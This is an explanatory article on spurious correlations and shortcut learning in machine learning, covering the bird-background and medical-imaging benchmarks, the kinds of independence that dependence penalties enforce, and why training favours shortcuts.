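# Spurious correlations in machine learning and the penalties that discourage dependence on group attributes

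## What is a spurious correlation, and when is relying on one a fault?

A correlation between the label a model should predict and some other property of the data is spurious if it holds in the training examples but need not hold in later use. A model trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds may depend on the scenery, because most waterbirds in its training photographs have water behind them. It then mislabels a duck in a field. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) lists similar failures in pneumonia diagnosis, where models depended on marks identifying the hospital, and in sentiment classification, where they depended on the frequency of very common words.

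One family of remedies adds a dependence penalty to the training objective. This term grows with the statistical dependence between a recorded attribute and either the model's output or its internal features. Whether the penalty helps depends on how the association arose and which kind of independence the penalty enforces.

### Classifiers, groups and accuracy

Supervised classification starts from examples, each of which pairs an input X, such as a photograph, with a label Y, such as "waterbird". A model is a function f with adjustable parameters θ that turns an input into a prediction Ŷ. A loss function ℓ assigns a number to each prediction, large when the prediction is far from the label. Standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation or ERM, looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over the n training examples:

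θ̂ = argmin_θ (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This formula does not restrict which properties of the input the model may use. Developers then measure accuracy on a test set, which consists of examples kept out of training. If the test set comes from the same source as the training data, using a pattern peculiar to that source raises accuracy on both. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, warn that performance on such a test set often fails to carry over to new clinical data for this reason.

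A neural network computes its prediction in stages. The second-to-last stage produces a vector of numbers, the representation φ(X), and the final layer h turns that vector into the prediction, Ŷ = h(φ(X)). A dependence penalty can act on the representation or on the prediction.

A training set might contain 100 photographs: 45 waterbirds on water, 5 waterbirds on land, 5 landbirds on water and 45 landbirds on land. These four combinations of label and attribute are called groups. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a real dataset on this pattern and scored models by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. One classifier might depend only on the background and answer "waterbird" whenever it shows water. Another might depend only on the bird and be right four times in five, whatever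 the background.

| Group | Images | Correct, background only | Correct, bird only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 45 | 45 | 36 |
| Waterbird on land | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Landbird on water | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Landbird on land | 45 | 45 | 36 |
| All | 100 | 90 | 80 |

The background classifier has higher average accuracy than the bird classifier (90% against 80%) but lower worst-group accuracy (0% against 80%). Its lead in average accuracy depends on how often each kind of bird appears on each background. Its average accuracy falls to 50% where half of each kind appears on each background, and to 10% where the training proportions are reversed, while the bird classifier's stays at 80%. The bird classifier is what Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, call risk-invariant, meaning that its expected loss stays the same however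 the link between label and attribute shifts, with the overall share of each label held fixed.

In this example, the background is the spurious attribute, A. It is a property of the input that correlates with the label in training but may not when the model is used. The bird's shape and plumage are core features because their relation to the label holds in every setting where people will use the model. A shortcut is a feature, such as a band of blue pixels, that reveals the spurious attribute and that the model uses to predict the label.

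Without the ten images that break the pattern, "waterbird" and "water background" would coincide exactly, and a perfect bird classifier and a perfect background classifier would both score 100% on the training data. Makar and colleagues therefore assume overlap, meaning that every combination of label and attribute occurs in training.

### How label and attribute come to go together

A label and an attribute can be associated without either causing the other, for example when they share a common cause. *Navigating Shortcuts* attributes the correlation between habitat and label in the bird example to the animal's appearance and abilities, which determine both where it lives and whether it counts as a waterbird. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from online shopping. People who review books may be more upbeat than people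 who review clothing, both in the tone of their reviews and in how readily they mark reviews as helpful. Positive tone and helpfulness votes then rise together because both depend on the type of product.

The other cause is selection, where the rule for admitting examples to the dataset depends on both label and attribute. Suppose there are 180 photographs, 45 in each of the four groups, so the background gives no information about the bird. A picture editor keeps every typical photograph and one in nine of the odd ones, leaving the 100 images above, in which the background predicts the bird correctly nine times in ten. Veitch and colleagues describe the same effect in a film dataset that admits only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies reach that number but only excellent horror films do, genre and rating become associated in the sample.

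Castro and colleagues explain the mechanism with a medical example. Sun exposure and genetic predisposition can both damage skin cells, and the two may be unrelated in the whole population. But among people who have the damage, those who saw little sun are more likely to carry the predisposition. Looking only at cases with the same value of a common effect makes its causes correlated, and inclusion in a dataset can be such an effect.

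Chance can also produce an association in a small sample, as Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) note in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*. Such an association tends to fade as the sample grows, but one that comes from a common cause or from selection persists however much more data researchers collect in the same way.

### Predicting effects and predicting causes

Prediction tasks also differ in the causal direction between the input and the label. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes causal prediction, which predicts an effect from its causes, from anti-causal prediction, which predicts a cause from its effects. Its example of anti-causal prediction is reading handwritten digits. A person intends to write a 7, and that intention drives the hand that produces the image, so the label causes the input. The bird photographs are anti-causal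 too, since the species determines what the camera records. So are the biographies in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026), where a person's occupation determines the duties the text describes, while gender shows in the names and pronouns.

Castro and colleagues distinguish causal from anti-causal prediction by asking whether editing the image beforehand could have changed the label. Predicting a skin lesion's biopsy result from a photograph is anti-causal, because editing the photograph would not change the result. Predicting a dermatologist's verdict of "suspicious" from the same photograph is causal, because the dermatologist formed the verdict by looking at the lesion, and a different picture could have changed it. Some labels are hard to classify this way. A radiology report is usually based on the scan,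 but the radiologist may also have seen blood results.

The causal direction matters because it determines which relationship is likely to stay fixed. In an anti-causal problem, the label gives rise to the input, and the stable part is P(X | Y). The classifier estimates the reverse, P(Y | X), which changes whenever the label frequencies change, even if waterbirds look the same as before. Veitch and colleagues show that the causal direction and the source of the association together determine which kind of independence a penalty should enforce.

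### Two kinds of independence

Marginal independence, Ŷ ⊥ A, means that the prediction has the same distribution for every value of the attribute: P(Ŷ | A = a) = P(Ŷ) for every a. Conditional independence, Ŷ ⊥ A | Y, requires this only among examples with the same label: P(Ŷ | A = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ | Y = y) for every a and y. Fairness researchers call these conditions demographic parity and equalized odds, respectively. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* that if a representation satisfies either condition, so does any prediction that depends only on that representation.

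The 100 images show how much the two conditions differ. Each entry below gives the share of birds that a classifier labels "waterbird", first on water and then on land.

| Classifier | All birds | Waterbirds | Landbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Bird only, right 80% of the time | 74% / 26% | 80% / 80% | 20% / 20% |
| Always right | 90% / 10% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
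| Always "waterbird" | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

Marginal independence requires the two figures under "All birds" to match. Conditional independence requires the two figures under "Waterbirds" to match, and likewise the two under "Landbirds". The background classifier violates both conditions. The bird classifier and the perfect classifier satisfy conditional independence but violate marginal independence, because a larger share of the birds on water than of those on land are waterbirds. The classifier that always gives the same answer satisfies both conditions but is useless, so a classifier must be accurate as well as satisfy independence.

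Marginal independence limits accuracy on these data. Each background has 50 images, so a classifier that satisfies the condition must label the same number of birds, k, as waterbirds on each. The true numbers are 45 on water and 5 on land, so the classifier makes at least |k − 45| errors on water and |k − 5| on land. These add up to at least 40 for any k, which means its accuracy cannot exceed 60%. Parikh and colleagues state that, in general, with two labels and two attribute values, the error rates for the two attribute values sum to at least the difference in how common the label is between them. The conflict disappears if label and attribute are independent in the data. With 25 images in every group, for example, the perfect classifier satisfies both conditions.

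### "Spurious" as a judgement about use

Statisticians call a correlation spurious when neither variable causes the other, but machine-learning researchers rarely use the word that way. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, coded 287 papers and found a causal definition in 12 (4%). The most common reason for calling a correlation spurious was that it fails to generalise to new data (44%). Other reasons were that it is irrelevant to the task (36%), harmful (28%) or unlike what a human would use (18%). A paper could be counted under more than one reason.

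These grounds can disagree with the statistical definition. Bell and Wang give the example of the height of the tide and the brightness of the night, which are correlated because the phase of the moon drives both. The correlation is spurious by that definition, but it is stable, so a model that predicts tides from brightness might do reasonably well. Even a perfect correlation can be spurious, as *Navigating Shortcuts* argues against Ye and colleagues, who define a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label. The objection is sound, since in a dataset with no waterbirds on land, the background would be a perfect predictor but still not a safe one.

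Whether a correlation is spurious, and whether relying on it is a fault, depends on the task and on where people will use the model. If the task were to label the habitat, the background would be the core feature and the bird would be the distraction. If the model will only ever run in the wetland that supplied its training data, and nine in ten birds there appear against their usual background, using the background does little damage to average accuracy, though the owner may still care about errors on the ducks in the field. Relying on the association becomes a fault when the association may change in use, or when errors on the rare groups matter in themselves. Bell and Wang complain that papers rarely specify the new conditions to which a model should generalise. Without that specification, "spurious" has no definite meaning, because every correlation fails under some imaginable distribution.

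Veitch and colleagues likewise leave the general question to the analyst as a "problem-specific judgement", but they isolate one case with a precise definition. Write X_A^⊥ for the part of the input that a change in A would leave untouched. The association between Y and A is purely spurious if

Y ⊥ X | X_A^⊥, A

In words, once we know the attribute's value and the part of the input it doesn't affect, the rest of the input adds no information about the label. Product reviews can violate this condition. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, and the detail makes it more helpful. Sentiment has then changed a part of the text that is relevant to the label, so a model that ignored everything sentiment affects would lose useful evidence.

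An attribute can also be worth keeping. Parikh and colleagues use breast cancer, which is very rare in men, as an extreme example of a disease whose frequency differs between groups. A risk score with the same distribution for men and women would have to overstate the risk to men or understate the risk to women. Being able to recover a patient's sex from a model's representation doesn't prove a fault either. Signs of a disease that is more common in one sex carry some information about sex, even if the model has learned only those signs.

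An unstable attribute may also be useful. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier (2023)* considers coloured images of digits in which shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in every setting, while the link between colour and label varies. A model that ignores colour is safe, but one that relearns how colour relates to the label in each new setting can be more accurate.

### One input at a time, or whole groups

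Intuitively, the prediction for a single input should not change if the same duck is moved from the pond to the field. Veitch and colleagues call this property counterfactual invariance. Let X(a) be the input as it would have been with the attribute set to a and all else unchanged. A predictor f is invariant if f(X(a)) = f(X(a′)) for every pair of values a and a′, except in cases of probability zero.

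Ordinary data cannot show whether a prediction would change if only the background changed, because each duck appears in front of only one background. A dependence penalty instead compares the distribution of predictions across groups of different birds. In an anti-causal problem, an invariant predictor must satisfy conditional independence, so a violation is evidence of a fault, but a predictor that satisfies conditional independence is not necessarily invariant.

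A contrived classifier shows why. In a large collection where half the birds in every group face left, it answers "waterbird" for left-facing birds on water and right-facing birds on land, and "landbird" otherwise. On either background, and for either kind of bird, it answers "waterbird" exactly half the time, so it satisfies both marginal and conditional independence. Yet changing the background behind any bird reverses the answer. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, use an example of the same form and prove that no set of independence conditions places any bound on how often a prediction stays the same when the attribute changes. The accuracy term in training would discourage this classifier, which is correct only half the time, but the theorem concerns what independence guarantees without that term.

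With text, a more direct check is possible because a program can produce the missing version of an input. Matton and colleagues prompt a language model to rewrite a passage so that only the attribute changes, for example by swapping the names and pronouns in a biography, and compare the classifier's predictions on the versions. If the rewrite also changes the description of the person's work, a changed prediction does not show that the classifier depends on gender.

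## Where has the problem been shown, and how large is it?

Researchers have measured the problem on benchmarks (public datasets with an agreed scoring method) and have also found it in real-world data, mostly medical. On four widely used benchmarks with recorded groups, models with standard training get 82% to 97% of examples right on average, but only 41% to 66% in the worst group. The gap depends on the dataset and, more than one might expect, on the training settings.

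### Benchmarks with recorded groups

Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto scenes from another. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water scenes show oceans or natural lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appears on its usual background. There are 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and only 56 waterbirds on land. In the test set, each kind of bird is split equally between the two backgrounds, so there are enough images of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them.

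CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs. The label is hair colour, blond or dark, and the spurious attribute is gender as annotators recorded it. Nobody manipulated these images. The training set has 71,629 dark-haired women, 66,874 dark-haired men, 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men.

In MultiNLI, a model is given two sentences and must decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Crowdworkers wrote the second sentences and often used negation words when writing contradictions. The spurious attribute is therefore whether the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". About 76% of the training pairs with such a word are contradictions, compared with a third of all pairs. The smallest group is the 1,521 pairs in which the second sentence contains a negation word but follows from the first.

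| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 4,795 | 162,770 | 206,175 |
| Smallest group | 56 | 1,387 | 1,521 |
| Always guessing the commonest label | 77% | 85% | 33% |
| Best guess from the attribute alone | 95% | 85% | 38% |
| Standard training, average | 97.3% | 94.8% | 82.5% |
| Standard training, worst group | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |

The guessing rows follow from the group sizes in training, and the other accuracies are test results from Sagawa and colleagues. On Waterbirds the background nearly determines the answer, but on CelebA knowing the gender does not improve the best guess, because most of the women have dark hair too. Gender could still affect a decision when the hair is hard to judge, since 24% of the women are blond and only 2% of the men. CelebA nonetheless has the largest gap between average and worst-group accuracy, at 54 percentage points,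 against 37 for Waterbirds and 17 for MultiNLI.

These figures come from networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained to at least 99.9% accuracy on the training data, even in the worst group, so the failure appeared only on new examples. When they instead stopped training the Waterbirds network after one pass through the data, average test accuracy fell slightly, to 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy fell to 6.7%. With a strong penalty on the size of the network's parameters, average accuracy was 95.7% and worst-group accuracy was 21.3%. Worst-group accuracy for one dataset and one type of network therefore ranged from 6.7% to 60.0% without any remedy, and a remedy can look very good or quite modest depending on which run it is compared with.

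Developers choose such settings using a validation set, which in Waterbirds has the same balanced backgrounds as the test set. Most developers would have a skewed validation set, and Sagawa and colleagues warn that this would probably make choosing settings by worst-group accuracy harder and noisier.

The version of CivilComments in *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) contains 450,000 comments on online articles. Crowdworkers recorded whether each comment was toxic and which demographic identities it mentioned. A model that associates mentions of an identity with toxicity will flag harmless comments about those people. Each of eight identities defines two groups, the toxic and the non-toxic comments that mention it, for a total of 16. The groups can overlap because a comment may mention several identities. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports 85.4% average accuracy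 and 63.7% worst-group accuracy for standard training.

### Digits and X-rays with a chosen correlation

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced Colored MNIST, a more artificial dataset of coloured digits like those described earlier. The task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, but a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both the training and test data. Each digit is red or green, and colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one half of the training data, 90% in the other half and 10% in the test set. Standard training scored about 87% on the training data and 17% on the test set, close to the 85% and 10% that a classifier using only colour would get.

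Because of the flipped labels, a classifier that identified every shape correctly would still do worse on the Colored MNIST training data than one that used only colour. This makes it a harder case than Waterbirds, where a perfect bird classifier would beat one that used only the background.

A compromise between natural and artificial data is to create a correlation by leaving out some real examples. With CheXpert, a collection of more than 200,000 chest X-rays from Stanford, researchers can make a patient's sex predict disease this way. From equal numbers of ill men, healthy men, ill women and healthy women, they might keep every ill man and every healthy woman but only a random ninth of the others. Then 90% of the men and 10% of the women in the training set are ill. The test set can have the same rate of illness in both sexes, or the training rates reversed.

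Random selection within each group changes how common the group is without changing what its X-rays look like. If the overall share of ill patients also stays fixed, any systematic change in accuracy between test sets comes from the changed link between sex and disease. The images are real and sex is visible in them, through breast tissue for example, so experimenters don't need to add an artificial cue. But they do choose the strength of the correlation, so accuracy on such a dataset provides little evidence of how often hospitals' own data are this skewed.

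### Do the benchmarks measure dependence on the shortcut?

A model may score low on its worst group because it depends on the spurious attribute or because the group is hard. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, took up this problem after noticing that different remedies work on different benchmarks. They compared the published scores from *Change is Hard*, which tested 22 methods. Scores on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with scores on CelebA, and negatively correlated with scores on NICO++, a set of photographs of objects in varied contexts. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++. Scores had a similar spread on Waterbirds and NICO++, so a ceiling on one of them does not explain the disagreement.

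Bell and colleagues propose that a valid benchmark should pass three tests. Standard training should do much worse on some groups than on others. Different methods should get different worst-group accuracies. And the benchmark should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do, and less like dissimilar ones. To decide which benchmarks are similar, they train the same network twice, once in the standard way (M_ERM) and once with reweighting (M_RW), which counts examples from small groups more heavily. They then compare how probable each model finds the correct labels in the worst test group:

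K = log [ P(Y_w | X_w, M_RW) / P(Y_w | X_w, M_ERM) ]

Here X_w and Y_w are the inputs and labels of the worst group. A large K means that discouraging use of the attribute makes that group much easier to predict, as we would expect if the shortcut had been causing the errors. A K near or below zero suggests that the errors have another cause.

| Benchmark | K | Spread of standard training's accuracy across groups (standard deviation, points) |
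|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.5 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 |
| NICO++ | −0.47 | 11.1 |

ImageNetBG, which tests whether object classifiers depend on backgrounds, fails all three tests. Accuracy hardly differs between its groups, so it has no real worst group. MultiNLI passes the tests on spread but fails the one on agreement. Accuracy does differ between its groups, but reweighting does not improve it in the worst one, which is consistent with negation words being only slightly useful for guessing the label. NICO++ is the clearest case of a dataset that is hard for reasons other than spurious correlations, since even the best method reaches only 38% accuracy in its worst group. Bell and colleagues also found a low K for Dollar Street, a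 collection of household photographs from around the world. Vision models do worse on its non-Western images, but a remedy for spurious correlations may not be the right way to improve them.

K also has weaknesses. It measures the problem by how well one remedy works, so if reweighting failed to stop a network from using the attribute, K would be low even if the network depended on it heavily. Bell and colleagues got almost the same values with a second remedy, which is reassuring, but that remedy uses the same group labels. They note that K values from image networks and text networks are not comparable. This weakens their verdict on MultiNLI, because the study has only one other text benchmark, CivilComments, and one comparison cannot show whether agreement declines as benchmarks become less alike.

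The case for keeping the better benchmarks is fairly strong. In Waterbirds, K rises when the researchers strengthen the link between bird and background and falls when they add noise to the background, as it should. Citybirds, their copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural scenes, has the same K of 1.32. The two get the highest scores for agreement, but this is expected of a dataset and its copy. Colored MNIST, CheXpert, CelebA and CivilComments also do reasonably well on all three tests. Computing worst-group accuracy also requires a recorded attribute, which most data used in practice lack.

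Bell and colleagues therefore advise developers to calculate K for their own data and use the method that did best on the valid benchmark with the closest K. In their trial, this gave or tied for the best result on five of eight datasets. Following the advice made little difference compared with using the method that had the best average over all benchmarks. It raised worst-group accuracy by at most 2.2 points, and on one dataset lowered it by 3.6 points.

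They also argue that nobody should use CelebA for benchmarking, even though it passes the technical tests, because it treats gender as a binary property that an outside annotator can judge from a face. Waterbirds or subsampled X-rays can replace it in new experiments, but many published comparisons still depend on it.

### X-rays, scanners and cameras

The best-documented naturally occurring cases come from medical data. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34% showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health, where about 1% did. A network correctly identified which institution an image came from more than 99.9% of the time.

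The usual score for such models is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen ill patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Ranking patients by institution alone gave an AUC of 0.86. The trained pneumonia model scored 0.93 on new images from the same two institutions and 0.82 on images from a third, in Indiana. Other differences between the patients may explain part of the drop, but the score of 0.93 overstated how well the model could recognise pneumonia.

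Many early COVID-19 datasets had a more extreme version of this problem. They took images of infected patients from one source and images of uninfected patients from another, so any peculiarity of the source predicted the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that detectors trained on such data relied partly on text markers and other features outside the lungs, and did much worse at other hospitals.

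*Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) tested whether pooling data from identical equipment avoids the problem. The study used photoacoustic imaging, in which a laser pulse makes tissue emit sound that an ultrasonic detector records. Its calf images came from two scanners of the same model and covered 295 people, about half of whom had peripheral artery disease. One scanner had broken sensors and left ring-shaped noise in its images. On the other, every eighth sensor responded slightly too early.

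The team corrected these faults as far as they could. They measured dependence with a normalised form of the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which is close to zero when two variables are unrelated. The dependence between image and scanner fell from 0.440 to 0.189, still well above the 0.043 between image and disease. A network trained on the corrected images identified the scanner with an AUC of 1.0. It scored 0.98 even from a patch of 3 by 3 millimetres, provided it had the images at all wavelengths.

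Whether a disease classifier used these traces depended on its training data. Bender and colleagues trained classifiers on sets of patients with correlations φ between scanner and disease ranging from −1 to 1. With no correlation, the classifier did about equally well on both scanners. At φ = −0.5, it did well on test data with the same or a stronger correlation, and steadily worse as the correlation weakened or reversed. With a perfect correlation, its predictions depended only on the scanner. Bias was evident even at a correlation strength of 0.25. If each scanner examines the same number of people and half of all the people are ill, this strength means that 62.5% of the people on one scanner are ill and 37.5% on the other. Such an imbalance could easily arise when two clinics pool their patient data.

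The scanner traces in this study are natural, but the researchers set the correlations themselves, so the study demonstrates a risk to future multi-hospital research rather than a failure in a clinic. The two scanners were also different versions of the same model, which may explain part of the difference between their images. A second type of network gave the same pattern. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models*, an earlier paper from the same group (Knopp, Bender and colleagues, 2025), had identified patients' sex as a shortcut in photoacoustic images. In the newer data, images depended less on sex than on the scanner, with HSIC values of 0.067 before correction and 0.103 after it.

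Developers can look for such risks before training a model. A tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration scores every recorded attribute of a dataset on two scales. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) calls these utility, the strength of the attribute's association with the label, and detectability, how well a model can infer the attribute from the input. An attribute needs both to be a likely shortcut, because a model must be able to infer it from the input and benefit from using it to predict the label.

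Researchers applied the auditing tool G-AUDIT to 25,331 images of skin lesions for classification as malignant or benign. The attributes with the highest combined scores for detectability and utility were the year of collection and the height and width of the original image. Image size has nothing to do with cancer, but it can indicate which camera or clinic produced the image. The original size remained detectable even after the researchers cropped and resized all the images to the same dimensions. Skin colour was fairly detectable but had a utility of zero, and sex scored low on both measures. An audit of only the patients' characteristics would have missed the attributes that posed the greatest risks.

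Drenkow and colleagues studied a dataset of doctors' notes used for recognising stigmatising language. In two of three tasks, they found that the clinical specialty was more strongly associated with the label than the patient's race or sex. But specialty can stand in for both, because all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients in the data were female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. A model that depends on specialty could therefore treat demographic groups differently without representing race or sex directly.

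G-AUDIT ranks risks but does not show that any trained model used the attributes it flags. The researchers estimate that a model that exploited the flagged attributes in the skin images could lose about 0.2 of AUC, but they derive this worst case from a synthetic attribute. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes a model that did use such a cue, a skin-cancer classifier that had learned to associate clinicians' pen marks with malignancy and produced 40% more false positives on images with those marks.

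Most documented cases come from medicine, partly because hospitals store the scanner, the site and the patient's sex with each image, which makes shortcuts easier to detect. Text classifiers have failed in similar ways. Bell and colleagues cite hate-speech detectors that responded to dialect and so produced a disproportionate number of false positives.

### Large vision-language models

The networks in most of these studies learned one narrow task from one dataset. Large vision-language models train on huge, varied collections with no single label to predict, and they answer free-form questions about images. Varied data might weaken any particular spurious correlation, since a model will have seen ducks, for example, in many places. But such data also contain far more correlations than anyone could list in advance, so researchers cannot simply define four groups and measure accuracy in each.

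*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) starts with questions about real images that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had answered wrongly. It uses human and model annotators, and synthetic images that test the suspected cause, to select the errors that came from a spurious correlation. The resulting benchmark covers 124 distinct types of error, each with one realistic multiple-choice question and ten synthetic ones, for 1,364 questions in all. The best of 15 vision-language models answered 37.1% correctly.

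The benchmark consists of situations chosen because they had misled one of the models, so that figure does not measure how often such models go wrong in ordinary use. Models from other developers failed on the same kinds of question, which shows that the weaknesses were widely shared. Accuracy rose to 78.4% after further training on synthetic examples of spurious correlations, so the questions were answerable. The models tested date from mid-2025 or earlier, and much more capable ones have appeared since. The scores are evidence that broad pretraining did not remove the problem in that generation, but they do not show how large it is in current models.

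## Why does training settle on the shortcut?

Training on Colored MNIST produces a colour classifier because colour predicts the training labels better than shape does. The shortcut is harder to explain on Waterbirds and CelebA, where a network could fit almost every training label from the core feature (the bird or the hair) alone. Yet networks that fit these data almost perfectly still fail on the rare groups.

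Many classifiers fit the training data equally well, so the explanation must lie in how training selects one. Researchers have found three mechanisms that favour the shortcut. Networks learn simple features first, the usual loss function rewards wide margins, and large models can memorise the counterexamples, such as waterbirds on land, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

### Simple features come first

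*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by how few straight pieces the decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. The decision boundary is the surface where a classifier switches from one label to the other. If a measurement is positive for one class and negative for the other, one piece is enough. If the classes alternate in five bands along the measurement's range, the boundary needs four.

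"The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks" describes experiments on datasets with one simple measurement and many banded ones, in which the two classes alternate across ranges of values. Each measurement predicted the label perfectly on its own. After training, scrambling the simple measurement across examples reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the others, even 249 of them, had no effect on accuracy. Networks trained without the simple measurement reached 100% accuracy, so they were able to learn the banded ones. The result was the same with images that showed a handwritten 0 above a car or a 1 above a truck. The networks used only the digit, although a network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

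The networks relied on the simple feature even when it was less accurate. When the simple measurement was right 95% of the time and the banded measurements were always right, the networks scored about 95% on test data. But these datasets are artificial, and Shah and colleagues only hypothesise that real spurious attributes are simple in the same sense. This seems plausible for colour compared with shape, and less obvious for gender compared with hair colour.

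Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that learning the simple feature first does not explain why training fails to pick up the core feature later. A proof by LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, fills part of this gap. It concerns a two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on a small random batch of examples. The label depends on whether two binary inputs differ, a rule known as XOR, so neither input alone helps predict it. A third input, the shortcut, agrees with the label in all but a small share q of examples.

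At first the weights on both features grow, but the shortcut has a large head start. Once the network confidently classifies the majority examples, where the shortcut works, their loss is close to zero and they contribute very little to further updates. The growth of the core feature's weight then slows exponentially. Even with enough data to learn XOR if there were no shortcut, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the counterexamples.

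The proof requires q to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. In simulations with a larger fixed share, some neurons did eventually learn the core feature, while others kept the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar also analyse an idealised single neuron in which the core feature grows at the rate

R(q) = 2q(1 − q) ln((1 − q)/q)

This is about 0.40 when 10% of examples are counterexamples and 0.09 when 1% are, so the core feature takes several times longer to learn at 1%. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that strong, frequent spurious features have a similar early advantage in a different simplified model of neural networks.

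The training algorithm also affects which feature a network relies on, and changing it can help or hurt depending on how strong the shortcut is. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compared SGD with Muon, a newer algorithm that rescales each update to have equal strength in all its directions. In their simplified models, SGD learns features one after another, strongest first, while Muon learns them all at once. They also trained networks on handwritten digits with an added bright pixel whose position indicated the correct digit. When they moved the pixel to a position that indicated a different digit, the SGD network more often followed the digit, while the Muon network more often followed the pixel. With a brighter pixel, however, Muon did better than SGD. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) found that Adam, another common algorithm, depended less than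 SGD on a simple spurious feature in artificial data.

### Wide margins can reward the shortcut

Simplicity cannot explain a preference between two features that are both linear. The loss function can. Write the label as Y = 1 or −1 and let f(X) be the classifier's score, whose sign gives the prediction. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss:

ℓ = log(1 + exp(−Y f(X)))

This loss falls as the score moves further to the correct side but never reaches zero, so training keeps changing the weights even after the model classifies every example correctly. For a linear score f(X) = w·X on data that a straight boundary can separate, gradient descent converges to the direction of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example. Equivalently, this classifier has the shortest weight vector w for which Y(w·X) ≥ 1 on every example. Its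 margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example, is 1/‖w‖.

Suppose each bird has a core score, positive for waterbirds and negative for landbirds, and a background score of 2 for water and −2 for land. The sign of the core score always gives the right label. Among waterbirds on water, the hardest example has a core score of 1. Among the few waterbirds on land, the hardest has a core score of 4. Landbirds mirror these values. The weights w_c on the core score and w_s on the background must satisfy

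w_c + 2w_s ≥ 1 and 4w_c − 2w_s ≥ 1

A classifier that uses only the core score needs w = (1, 0), with length 1 and margin 1. The shortest vector that meets both conditions is w = (0.4, 0.3), with length √(0.16 + 0.09) = 0.5 and margin 2. Adding the shortcut doubles the margin. The table gives each bird's distance from the boundary, which is negative if the bird is on the wrong side.

| Bird | Core score | Background score | Distance, core only | Distance, maximum margin |
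|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest training waterbird on water | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Hardest training waterbird on land | 4 | −2 | 4 | 2 |
| New waterbird on land | 1 | −2 | 1 | −0.4 |

The new bird is no harder to recognise than one of the training birds on water, but the maximum-margin classifier misclassifies it. Using the shortcut moves hard majority examples away from the boundary. It also moves the counterexamples closer, but they are far enough away that this can happen without reducing the margin.

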